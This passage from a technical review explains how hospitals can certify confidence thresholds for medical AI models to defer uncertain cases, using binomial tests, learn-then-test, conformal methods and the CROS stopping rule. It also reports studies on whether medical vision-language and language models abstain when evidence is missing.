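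If every candidate rule fails, the hospital has no approved rule. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, warn against adopting the best of the failed candidates. If the hospital changes a rule after seeing the labels, it needs to test the new version on patients whose data it has not yet used. It can use a further group to measure how an approved rule performs, but should not use that group to revise the rule.

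All of a patient's images and questions belong in the same group, since a rule tuned on one film may seem to work well when tested on another film of the same chest. Systems with more adjustable parts need more groups. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) describes a deferral method for medical VLMs that uses five groups: one to recognise unfamiliar images, one to make design choices, one to calibrate the deferral score, one to calibrate the answer thresholds and one for the final test. The method uses the fourth group only after the earlier choices are fixed.

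### Why a threshold looks better on the cases that chose it

Suppose ten candidate rules all have a true selective error of 8%, and the hospital wants 5% or less. On 100 accepted cases, each rule has an 18% chance of making five errors or fewer and appearing to meet the limit. If the hospital tested each rule on separate cases, the chance that at least one would appear to meet it would be 86%. Thresholds on a single score share most of their accepted cases, so the chance is smaller for them, but the lowest observed error rate still tends to understate the true error of the threshold that produced it.

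Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured the problem on questions about medical images. They repeatedly picked the loosest threshold that kept the error at or below 20% on the labelled questions, then checked it on new ones. The error exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. We would expect about half to fail, because when a threshold is set right at the limit, the error on new questions is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. When they required a statistical safety margin, the error exceeded 20% in only one of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%.

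### The exact binomial test

The safety margin can come from an exact binomial test, which Dong and colleagues used to limit the answers lost by stopping early. Here it gives the chance of so few errors among the accepted cases if the true selective error were right at the limit. For a single frozen threshold with a limit of 5%, n accepted cases and E errors:

p-value = Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to E

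Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For 95% certainty, the threshold passes if the p-value is at most 5%.

| Accepted cases | Errors | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.85% | Pass |
| 100 | 1 | 3.71% | Pass |
| 100 | 2 | 11.83% | Fail |
| 124 | 2 | 4.95% | Pass |

Two errors in 100 cases is an observed rate of 2%, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.2%. The test can therefore reject a good rule when there are too few cases. A rule with a true error rate of 2% would pass 40% of the time with 100 accepted cases and about 85% of the time with 300.

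Only accepted cases count towards n, so the test needs more than n labelled patients. If one error is as bad as 50 reviews, the error rate limit is 2%, and the smallest set that can pass is 149 accepted cases with no errors. A model that answers 60% of cases would need about 250 labelled patients to reach that number.

### Testing more than one threshold

A hospital usually wants to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this without losing the guarantee on the error rate. The method computes a p-value for each threshold and corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of approving any threshold whose error rate is too high stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The hospital can then use any threshold that passed, including the one with the highest coverage.

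The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which takes at least 117 instead of 59 accepted cases without an error. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which applies such tests to vision-language models, notes that scanning the thresholds without this correction gives higher coverage but no guarantee.

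Fixed-sequence testing, the strict-to-loose procedure that Dong and colleagues used, avoids dividing the 5% among thresholds because it stops at the first failure. A very strict starting threshold may accept only 30 cases, too few to pass even if none is an error. The sequence would then end before reaching a threshold that could pass. Results from the selection patients can show where to start.

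Learn-then-test suits selective error because it does not require the error rate to fall every time the threshold is raised. Raising a threshold can remove correct answers but leave a confident mistake, which increases the error rate among the remaining answers.

Few thresholds pass when the calibration set is small. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 text models on two general benchmarks, with 200 calibration questions for each. With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 model-benchmark pairs had a threshold that passed, and with a limit of 10% none did. In two of the three, the confidence score contributed little. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, was right on 91.8% of the science questions, so its approved threshold accepted 99.8% of them. In the third, the same model answered questions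 built around common misconceptions. It was wrong on 21.5% of them overall, but accepting only the 43.6% that met the confidence threshold reduced the error rate to 14.2%.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled chest films and wants the set to leave out the right answer at most 10% of the time. For each film, it computes one minus the probability the model gave the right answer, then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values. If that value is 0.70, the set for a new film includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "pneumothorax" and 0.1 to "no pneumothorax", the set contains only "pneumothorax", and the system can give that answer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both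 answers, so the system defers the film to a radiologist.

The 10% limit applies to all films, including the deferred ones. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all the mistakes are among the films with a single answer. If half the films get a single answer, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, can leave the same gap. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) used it to limit unsafe decisions by a classifier of retinal photographs. A decision counted as unsafe if the system accepted it and it missed a disease or misjudged whether the eye was normal. With the limit set at 5% of all patients, the system accepted 37.7% of 640 test photographs and made unsafe decisions on 5.5% of the full set, or about 15% of the photographs it accepted.

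The 5% guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many patients, so a result of 5.5% is consistent with it. When the researchers repeated the random split, the unsafe rate averaged 4.9%, but in a tenth of the splits it was 6.9% or more. Learn-then-test instead limits the chance that the hospital's own calibration set leads to a threshold with an error rate above the chosen limit. Using this method, Sulman and colleagues could guarantee with 90% certainty that the selective error was below 20%, at 44.8% coverage.

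### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods limit the average risk over patients like those in the calibration set. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss on one new case drawn at random. A threshold with a 5% error rate can therefore accept a film on which the model has a 40% chance of being wrong, as long as enough other films are easy.

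An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, work out how much protection is left for patients who have the condition. If a conformal set may miss the right answer in a share α of all patients, and a share π have the condition, then:

share of affected patients whose set includes the condition ≥ 1 − α/π

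In the lung cancer data, 22.8% of patients had the outcome the model was predicting. With α at 10%, the guarantee ensures coverage for only 56% of them. If 5% of chest films showed a pneumothorax and α were 5%, a system could miss every pneumothorax and still satisfy the guarantee.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each answer, calibrated only on patients for whom that answer is right. At a 10% error limit, this requires at least nine patients with the condition. With fewer, the method has to include the condition in every patient's set of possible answers, so it can't clear anyone. Li and colleagues found that their data had too few patients with the condition for separate thresholds to be useful. These thresholds cleared fewer affected patients by mistake, but only because they sent nearly everyone to review.

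The guarantees also assume that future patients resemble the calibration patients, and RetinaGuard's 5% limit failed on photographs from a new population.

### CROS: a rule to stop, continue or defer

Wu and Rus applied these tests to a complete step-by-step diagnostic procedure. Their method, CROS (Clinical Risk-constrained Optimal Stopping), works with a language model that reads a patient's history and proposes a diagnosis and the next medical test. After each step, CROS accepts the diagnosis, allows the proposed test or defers to a clinician, but it never chooses the test itself. The data are text and test results, not images, but a medical VLM could use the same rule with more reasoning in place of each medical test.

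A separate estimator scores the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. It uses the probabilities of the possible diagnoses, the number of steps so far, the cost, the share of missing results and the model's own stop score. A CROS rule has a risk threshold τ and a maximum number of tests h:

- Accept the diagnosis at the first step where the risk is at most τ.
- Defer if the risk is still above τ after h tests.

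One of the chosen rules has τ = 0.33 and h = 3. If a patient's risk is 0.50 on the history alone, 0.41 after one test and 0.30 after two, the system gives its diagnosis after the second test. A patient whose risk never drops to 0.33 has all three tests before the system defers. CROS does not forecast whether another test will help, so it can't defer early when the remaining tests won't help.

Wu and Rus used data from 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. They used 935 patients to train the model and the risk estimator, 165 to choose the rules, 367 for calibration and 367 for evaluation. Their final targets were a selective error of at most 25% and coverage of at least 70%, but they chose the rules using stricter targets of 20% and 80% to allow for chance variation.

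Thirteen values of h, with ten thresholds for each, gave 130 candidate rules. The final version, CROS-Mix, picks one of three rules at random for each patient, with probabilities chosen to minimise cost while meeting the stricter targets. Mixing rules can achieve a balance of error, coverage and cost that no single candidate offers.

On the calibration patients, CROS-Mix gave 280 diagnoses and got 51 wrong. Wu and Rus ran one exact test for each target:

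- If the true selective error were 25%, the chance of 51 or fewer errors in 280 would be 0.43%.
- If the true coverage were 70%, the chance of 280 or more diagnoses in 367 patients would be 0.44%.

A rule must pass both tests, so the larger p-value decides. At 0.44%, it is well below 5%.

### What CROS achieved

To compare the rules fairly, Wu and Rus ran the model through 12 tests for every patient and then applied each stopping rule to the stored results. The table covers the 367 evaluation patients. Cost is in arbitrary units, where a blood count is 1, a CT scan is 12 and a deferral is 10.

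| Rule | Selective error | Coverage | Tests per patient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History alone | 28.3% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| All 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 12 | 51.9 |
| Model stops by itself | 30.8% | 100% | 1.53 | 8.14 |
| Model stops by itself, defers if confidence is low | 23.2% | 77.4% | 1.53 | 10.40 |
| Threshold on the highest diagnosis probability | 25.7% | 79.6% | 3.64 | 18.11 |
| Cheapest rule, ignoring the targets | 20.2% | 85.0% | 0 | 1.50 |
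| Best single CROS rule | 17.5% | 80.9% | 0.87 | 6.47 |
| CROS-Mix | 16.9% | 78.8% | 0.68 | 5.57 |

CROS-Mix cut the error rate from 30.8% to 16.9%, but part of that gain came from deferring about a fifth of the patients. A closer comparison is the rule that lets the model stop by itself and also defer, because its coverage is similar. CROS-Mix's error rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than that rule's (95% interval 2.2 to 10.5), and it used fewer than half as many tests.

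Most of the improvement seems to come from the risk estimator. The model's own stop score ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.715 for its highest diagnosis probability and 0.853 for the estimator. Removing the number of steps, the cost and the missing results from its inputs barely changed the estimator's AUROC. The estimator probably learned from the labelled patients which diagnoses the model tends to get wrong.

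More testing did not make the model more accurate. Its error rate was 28.3% on the history alone, 27.5% after one test and 35.7% after eight. Every figure covers the same patients, so the selection effect that made MedAlign's halted chains look better does not explain the rise. But at each step, between 62% and 79% of the tests requested had no result on record, because results were available only for tests that clinicians had done. The model may have handled these gaps badly, so these error rates are weak evidence of how real test results would affect its accuracy.

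There are two reasons not to rely on CROS yet. First, Wu and Rus describe their results as exploratory. They had already seen the calibration and evaluation labels during earlier work, so the p-values do not amount to a guarantee. Second, when they redrew the split between training and selection patients 20 times, CROS-Mix met its targets in only six of the splits, while the best single rule met them in 15. The mixture may be more fragile because minimising cost leaves it only just meeting the targets, and 165 patients are too few to locate precisely the point where it would start to miss them.

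The error rate also differed widely between diseases. In the run with 288 diagnoses on the evaluation patients, the system got three of 85 wrong for appendicitis, nine of 18 for diverticulitis and all ten for nonspecific abdominal pain. Some of the histories named a diagnosis, and masking those names raised the error rate of CROS-Mix from 16.9% to 18.4%, though that difference could be chance. Even at 16.9%, answering is justified only if an error is less than about six times as bad as a review.

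### How much work each estimator can take over

*Adapt or Calibrate?* applies learn-then-test to medical images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine confidence estimators by their certified coverage, the share of answers a system can accept under a threshold that passes the test. They set an error limit of 20% and required 95% certainty of meeting it. Five general-purpose vision-language models answered questions from SLAKE (radiology), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image). GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and no clinician checked its labels.

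The table shows six of the nine estimators on SLAKE, with one threshold for all five models, set using about 1,000 labelled questions. The last three estimators use a model's internal state. The researchers trained them on questions about everyday photographs, as a hospital without medical labels would have to.

| Estimator | AUROC | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.66 | 11.5% |
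| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.65 | 9.9% |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 0% |
| SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 0.68 | 7.6% |
| BICR | 0.70 | 6.0% |

BICR had the best AUROC, but its certified coverage was only about half that of the simple token average. InternalInspector had the lowest calibration error, at 3 percentage points, but its certified coverage was also below that of the token average. Certified coverage depends on whether nearly all of the most confident answers are correct, while AUROC reflects the whole ranking. A hospital that wants to automate some of its reading should therefore compare estimators by certified coverage.

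The training data also matter. SAPLMA ranked SLAKE answers far better when Xie and colleagues trained it on SLAKE itself, although they also used a different model.

The low coverage in the table comes partly from using one threshold for five models of very different accuracy. With a separate threshold for each model, the best estimator certified 48% to 55% of SLAKE answers for each of the three most accurate models, but at most 5% for the other two. On PATH-VQA, none of the four estimators tested this way certified any answers for any model.

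### Counting patients, not answers

The binomial test assumes independent cases, but repeated questions about one image are not independent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first treated the five models' answers to the same question as five separate cases. BICR then certified 26.9% of the SLAKE answers, but the error rate on new questions exceeded the 20% limit. When they counted each question once, BICR certified 6.0%.

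SLAKE also has almost 12 questions per image, and every image in the test half also appeared in the calibration half. When the researchers counted each image once, nothing could be certified on SLAKE with any of the nine estimators without further training. A hospital should likewise count each patient once, or it will overstate how much evidence it has.

### Spending scarce labels

A hospital with 1,000 labelled questions can use all of them to set the threshold, or it can use half to retrain the confidence estimator on its own images and the rest to set the threshold. The answering model stays the same either way. Retraining should improve the estimator's ranking, but it leaves fewer labels for setting the threshold.

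When all five models shared one threshold, retraining never gave worse results for the same estimator. On SLAKE, 1,000 labels raised BICR's certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%, or from zero to 30.6% when each image counted once. On PATH-VQA, 2,500 labels raised it from zero to 11.4%. With 250 labels or fewer, neither approach certified any coverage on any collection.

Most hospitals would use only one model, and for them the answer depends on which model they use and the number of labels. The table gives BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE, averaged over five random draws of the labels.

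| Model | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, half for retraining | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original estimator already ranked answers well enough that using all 500 labels to set the threshold worked far better than using some for retraining. With 1,000 labels, retraining did better for four of the five models. The averages for 500 labels are unstable because in several cells some draws certified no answers. With 500 labels, using a smaller share for retraining can help. When all five models shared one threshold, using a quarter of the labels for retraining certified 14.5%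 of the answers, compared with 9.8% for an even split.

Part of the gain from retraining came from learning which questions the models often get wrong. A simple classifier that used the question but not the image had an AUROC of 0.79 on SLAKE, compared with 0.70 for the original BICR and 0.84 for the retrained version. But it certified only 13.3% of the answers, about a third as many as the retrained version. Researchers who report a better AUROC after retraining should include a question-only baseline.

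Under stricter error limits, almost no answers could be automated. At a 10% limit, no estimator certified any answers with one threshold for all five models, although the best single model reached 26.9% on SLAKE after retraining. At 5%, no threshold passed in any of 462 combinations. This is partly because the researchers tried 100 thresholds each time and used a slightly cautious bound, so a threshold needed at least 168 accepted answers without an error to pass at 5%. A hospital that chose one threshold in advance would need 59 error-free answers.

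A hospital can try both ways of using its labels and keep the one that certifies more, but choosing between them is another round of selection. It should therefore run each at 97.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence overall.

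## Testing whether the model defers when it should

A threshold that passes a statistical test limits the average error rate for patients like those in the calibration set. The system may still fail when patients differ from that set, when the request leaves out a vital fact, or when the image doesn't show the finding in question. Researchers look for these failures by testing the system on a new group of patients, building cases where it clearly should defer, and reporting results separately for each condition.

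### Glioma patients and healthy volunteers

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested a confidence gate on 3,888 brain MRI slices. Scans of 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, provided 840 slices with an outlined abnormality and 366 without one. The other 2,682 slices came from 100 healthy volunteers and all counted as normal. Eight vision-language models with public weights, the largest with 27 billion parameters, judged whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality.

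For each model, the researchers searched for the confidence threshold that accepted the most slices from glioma patients within a given error limit. At a limit of 5%, no threshold worked for any of the eight models. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and the other models at most 2.5%. The table gives the results at 20%. Its last column shows a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "tumour" answers, all "no tumour" answers or all answers, whichever covers the most slices within the limit.

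| Model | Tumour slices caught | Normal slices from glioma patients called normal | Volunteer slices called normal | Coverage at 20% error, confidence gate | Coverage at 20% error, ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3% | 61.5% | 95.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8% | 87.2% | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 98.4% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.9% | 47.3% | 27.4% | 0% | 0% |
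| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 70.2% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 60.1% | 69.0% | 57.8% | 0% |

None of the models did this task well, and their stated confidence barely reflected that. MedGemma-4B had an average confidence of 0.95 while missing more than half of the tumour slices. The models detected between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions, which had an area of 0.25 to 1 square centimetre. Confidence changed little with lesion size. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. A clinician who relied on the model's confidence would have almost no warning about the lesions it was most likely to miss.

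To partly check whether debatable labels caused the failure at 5%, the researchers kept only large lesions and normal slices at least 10 millimetres from any outlined tissue. They ran four models on this easier set, and again no threshold met the 5% limit. Results at the looser limits depended more on which slices were used. At the 20% limit, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage rose from 2.5% to 56%, because the overall error rate of its "tumour" answers was now only just over the limit, and a threshold could bring it under.

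### Why the gate depended on the patients

Gemma-4-12B's average stated confidence depended on which answer it gave, not on whether the answer was right. It averaged 0.97 when the model reported a tumour and 0.905 when it reported none, and each average was the same for correct and incorrect answers.

If the model gave exactly these two numbers every time, a threshold of 0.95 would accept every "tumour" answer and defer the rest. The accepted answers would be wrong 17% of the time for the glioma patients and every time for the healthy volunteers.

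Sabbaghziarani and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. Let c be the stated confidence and z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their covariance is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence. It splits into three terms:

cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (r₁ − r₀) + q × cov(c, z | "tumour") + (1 − q) × cov(c, z | "no tumour")

Here q is the share of "tumour" answers. The average confidence is μ₁ for "tumour" answers and μ₀ for "no tumour" answers, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of those answers that are right. The first term is positive when the answer with the higher average confidence is also the more reliable one. Which answer is more reliable depends on the patients. The other two terms are positive when right answers have higher confidence than wrong answers of the same kind, for example when correct tumour calls have higher confidence than false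 alarms. Without such a difference, a gate can only accept or reject all answers of one kind.

For Gemma-4-12B, the last two terms are close to zero. Among the glioma patients, 52% of its answers were "tumour", and 83% of those were right, compared with 44% of its "no tumour" answers. The first term is therefore about 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × 0.38 = +0.006. Among the volunteers, none of its "tumour" answers were right and all of its "no tumour" answers were, so the first term is about 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (−1) = −0.016. These figures are approximate because the confidence averages pool the two groups. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, although for two of them it was close to zero in both groups.

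The two groups also differ in scanners and image preparation. The skull has been removed from the glioma images but not from the volunteer images, so the models could distinguish the groups without using the brain itself. To isolate the effect of the patient mix, the researchers reweighted the glioma slices to simulate different shares of tumour slices. If 100 in every 1,000 slices showed a tumour, Gemma-4-12B would make 62 correct tumour calls and 268 false ones. That means 81% of its tumour calls would be wrong, compared with 17% at the original tumour share of 70%. A hospital that moves a gate from a cancer clinic to an emergency department could see a similar change, even with the same scanner and model.

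An average can hide a useful subset of answers, and Gemma-4-12B's most confident answers did meet the 10% limit. But at the 20% limit, accepting all its "tumour" answers, regardless of confidence, gave higher coverage than the confidence gate. For MedGemma-4B at 20%, the same rule gave 35.2% coverage, while the gate accepted nothing. This is probably because MedGemma gave higher confidence scores to its "no tumour" answers, only 38% of which were right, so any threshold accepted those first. An engineer should check that a proposed gate beats the rule that ignores confidence, since that rule takes only minutes to compute.

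### Why healthy volunteers make a misleading test

Every volunteer slice is normal, so the only error a model can make on them is to report a tumour, and a program that always answered "no tumour" would get a perfect score. InternVL2.5-8B reported a tumour on 4.3% of the volunteer slices. It would pass a 5% error limit on volunteers without deferring any cases, yet it missed 58% of the tumour slices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would pass a 20% limit without deferring any cases, but it missed 96% of the tumour slices.

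The test also penalises better models. Gemma-4-12B, the only model with useful coverage at the 10% limit, reported a tumour on almost half of the volunteer slices. Testing on healthy volunteers can show how many false alarms to expect in people without disease, but a hospital also needs to test on affected patients to find out what the gate lets through. The hospital should test the gate separately on each clinic's patients.

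### Questions that have no right answer

A model should defer when it can't answer a question from the information it has. *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a text benchmark built around such cases, in which some questions leave the right answer out of the options and others are unanswerable. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) summarises Griot and colleagues' finding that models can do well on standard medical questions and still fail to recognise a missing answer, an unanswerable question or a gap in their own knowledge.

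*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the newer GPT-5.5. Each model gave an answer, a confidence and a judgement on whether it needed more information.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 28% | 6% |
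| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, so failures in older models are a poor guide to newer ones. The gain can't be credited to the newer generation alone, because GPT-4.1-nano is the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its wrong answers had high average confidence. Its overall ECE and AUROC look good, so a calibration report that gave only those figures would miss this weakness.

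### Questions with one fact removed

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used 1,007 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam set, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial collection for medical students and doctors. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts, picked the one that mattered most for the answer and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then prepared the complete and incomplete questions both with and without an option to abstain, which gave four versions of each question.

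They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, and four commercial models, of which GPT-4.1 was the most capable. To measure uncertainty, they counted how many options a conformal set needed to include the right answer 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain raised this number much more than removing the key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts made little difference to whether the models abstained. Turning on the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode made them slightly less likely to abstain.

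The abstain option has an effect partly because any extra option takes some of the probability and gives the set one more possible member. The small effect of removing the deciding fact is more worrying, because a model that barely becomes less certain without it was probably relying on other cues, such as which diagnosis usually goes with the rest of the case.

In a small check of how this affects deferral, human annotators reviewed 50 questions answered by Qwen models and judged, for 49 of the incomplete versions, whether a clinician would abstain. They judged that a clinician would abstain in 38, but the models abstained in only five of those, a recall of 13%. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which is poor even at the upper end.

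The model also abstained in two of the 11 cases where a clinician could still have answered, so five of its seven abstentions were appropriate, a precision of 71%. Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random would have had a precision of about 78%, because abstention was appropriate in 78% of these cases. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the model can pick the right cases, and these seven give no evidence that it can.

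The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Its instructions were that one option was correct and that the model should make its best effort to select that option, which discourages abstaining. A hospital can write a prompt that explicitly permits deferral, but it should test whether that permission is enough.

### Images with the lesion hidden

Researchers can also test a medical VLM by covering the finding in an image, so that the model lacks the visual evidence for a diagnosis. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, masked the main lesion in 200 photographs of skin conditions and asked MedGemma-4B for the diagnosis. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example it also described features of a lesion that was not visible.

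The researchers then changed the prompt so that the model had to describe the lesion's location, type, border, colour and texture before choosing a diagnosis. Abstention rose from 12% to 72%. The model could therefore often recognise that the lesion was not visible, but it seldom abstained unless it had to describe the lesion first.

Both printed prompts told the model to pick the most likely condition from a list, and neither offered a way to abstain, so some of the 88% may be due to the model following that instruction. This makes the improvement more impressive, since the model had to depart from the instruction to abstain. With the new prompt, it still diagnosed 56 of the 200 masked images (28%). Every image had its lesion hidden, so the test can't measure how often the new prompt would make the model withhold a diagnosis it could have made correctly.

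On intact photographs, describing the image first made the model more accurate in all five collections. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 24.8% on Fitzpatrick17k, which covers 20 conditions in this test, and from 46.2% to 62.3% on PAD-UFES-20, which covers six. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wu, Yang and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on medical images. The results may differ because listing five visible features directs the model to the image, while an open chain of thought lets it move on to an argument after one cursory description. The two studies also used different tasks, so an engineer should compare both prompts with a direct answer on local images.

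The internal measurements fit this account. When MedGemma answered directly on Fitzpatrick17k, 2.9% of its attention went to the image as it wrote, compared with 4.0% when it described the lesion first. Across six kinds of image, including chest X-rays and CT, this share was 30% to 40% higher when the model described the image first. The image encoder alone, which matches photographs to condition names, averaged 10 percentage points higher accuracy than the full model across four skin collections. The model therefore had useful visual information that it did not use in its answers. Disagreement between the encoder and the written answer might be a reason to defer that takes little computation to check, but this would need its own test.

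Hospitals regularly produce blurred images, garbled requests and films attached to the wrong question, whereas hidden lesions are an artificial problem. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical VLMs on chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina, using corrupted images, corrupted text, and images that did not match the text. The models gave confident wrong answers. The proposed system can ask for clarification as well as answer or abstain. If a doctor asks about a pneumothorax and the attached film shows a knee, requesting the right film is more useful than deferring to a radiologist, who could not answer the question from the knee film either.

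### Evidence that weakens by degrees

Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence, whereas the tests above removed it altogether, and the results are more favourable to stated confidence. The task was to decide whether an older patient's memory problems came from probable Alzheimer-type disease or from depression. Nazzal wrote 45 invented case descriptions in which the evidence ranged from strongly favouring one diagnosis, through evenly balanced, to strongly favouring the other. At each level, some cases were clear, some contained conflicting signs and some lacked a useful piece of information. Each case appeared with three versions of the prompt, making 135 trials, of which 108 had a right answer.

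Nazzal mainly tested GPT-4.1-nano, which was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials. Its average confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, 70% when it was clear but evenly balanced, and 64% when it was balanced and incomplete. In all 27 balanced trials, the model correctly indicated that more information was needed. After adjusting for the strength of the evidence and the prompt, its confidence was about five points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The AUROC was 0.88.

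Stated confidence can therefore follow the evidence, at least on a narrow question with carefully controlled cases. Missing information lowered confidence by about five points, but conflicting information had almost no effect. The model did worst on cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease but included signs of depression. It was right in only four of nine of those trials, with an average confidence of 73%.

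A confidence threshold would not separate the Alzheimer cases from safer ones. When the evidence moderately favoured depression and some information was missing, the model's average confidence was 71% and every answer was right. A threshold set to defer the Alzheimer cases would tend to defer these depression cases first. The evidence conflicts in a similar way in the chest film with a blurred line, where some features suggest a collapsed lung and others a skin fold.

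The AUROC of 0.88 is based on only seven wrong answers, all on cases moderately favouring Alzheimer-type disease. All three prompts used the same cases, so the nine trials in the worst group come from three descriptions. On the much broader MetaMedQA questions, the same model had an AUROC of 0.58. A hospital that tested the model's confidence on one narrow diagnostic question could greatly overestimate how reliable that confidence is.

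Nazzal also ran four other OpenAI models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, GPT-4.1-mini 0.79 and GPT-5-nano 0.64. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got all 108 trials right, so its AUROC is undefined. Its confidence averaged 79% and still varied with the evidence. Tests of strong models will need harder cases, particularly ones with conflicting evidence, to produce enough errors to measure whether deferral works.

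### Patients with rare conditions

A gate can meet its error limit overall but still fail patients who have an uncommon condition. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examined this problem in intensive care. The study used small neural networks, not vision-language models, to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. The inputs were the patient's measurements over time, a chest X-ray or both, and the gate rejected the predictions with the highest entropy.

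Rejecting uncertain predictions often left a less accurate set behind, when it should have left a more accurate one. For MedFuse, the most accurate of the three networks that combined both sources, the average AUROC for telling affected patients from unaffected ones fell from 0.739 with no rejection to 0.705 when averaged over all levels of rejection. The other two combined networks and both single-source ones also got worse. The problem was greatest for the less common conditions.

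Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration that does not show in overall figures. MedFuse had an average ECE of 2 percentage points, but its ECE was 49 points among patients who had the condition in question and 9 points among those who did not. The gate performed worse when the error among affected patients was higher.

A perfectly calibrated model can have a large error among affected patients, so the 49 points alone don't show that the model is poorly calibrated. If 8% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone a probability of 8%, its ECE is zero, but its error among affected patients is 92 points because all of them have the condition. MedFuse's results for a group of upper respiratory diseases were similar, with an overall ECE of 0.7 points and an error of 92 points among affected patients. The large figure does show that the model gave many affected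 patients a confident "no", but not that recalibration would help, and temperature scaling left the AUROC after rejection unchanged.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. The model gives 100 patients a probability of 32% and the other 900 a probability of 2%. Both probabilities are accurate, so the groups contain 32 and 18 affected patients. The gate defers the 100 uncertain patients and clears the rest. Selective error is 2%, which is low enough even if one error counts as much as 50 reviews. But the AUROC falls from 0.78 among all patients to 0.50 among those cleared, because all 900 have the same score. The gate also wrongly clears 18 of the 50 patients with the condition.

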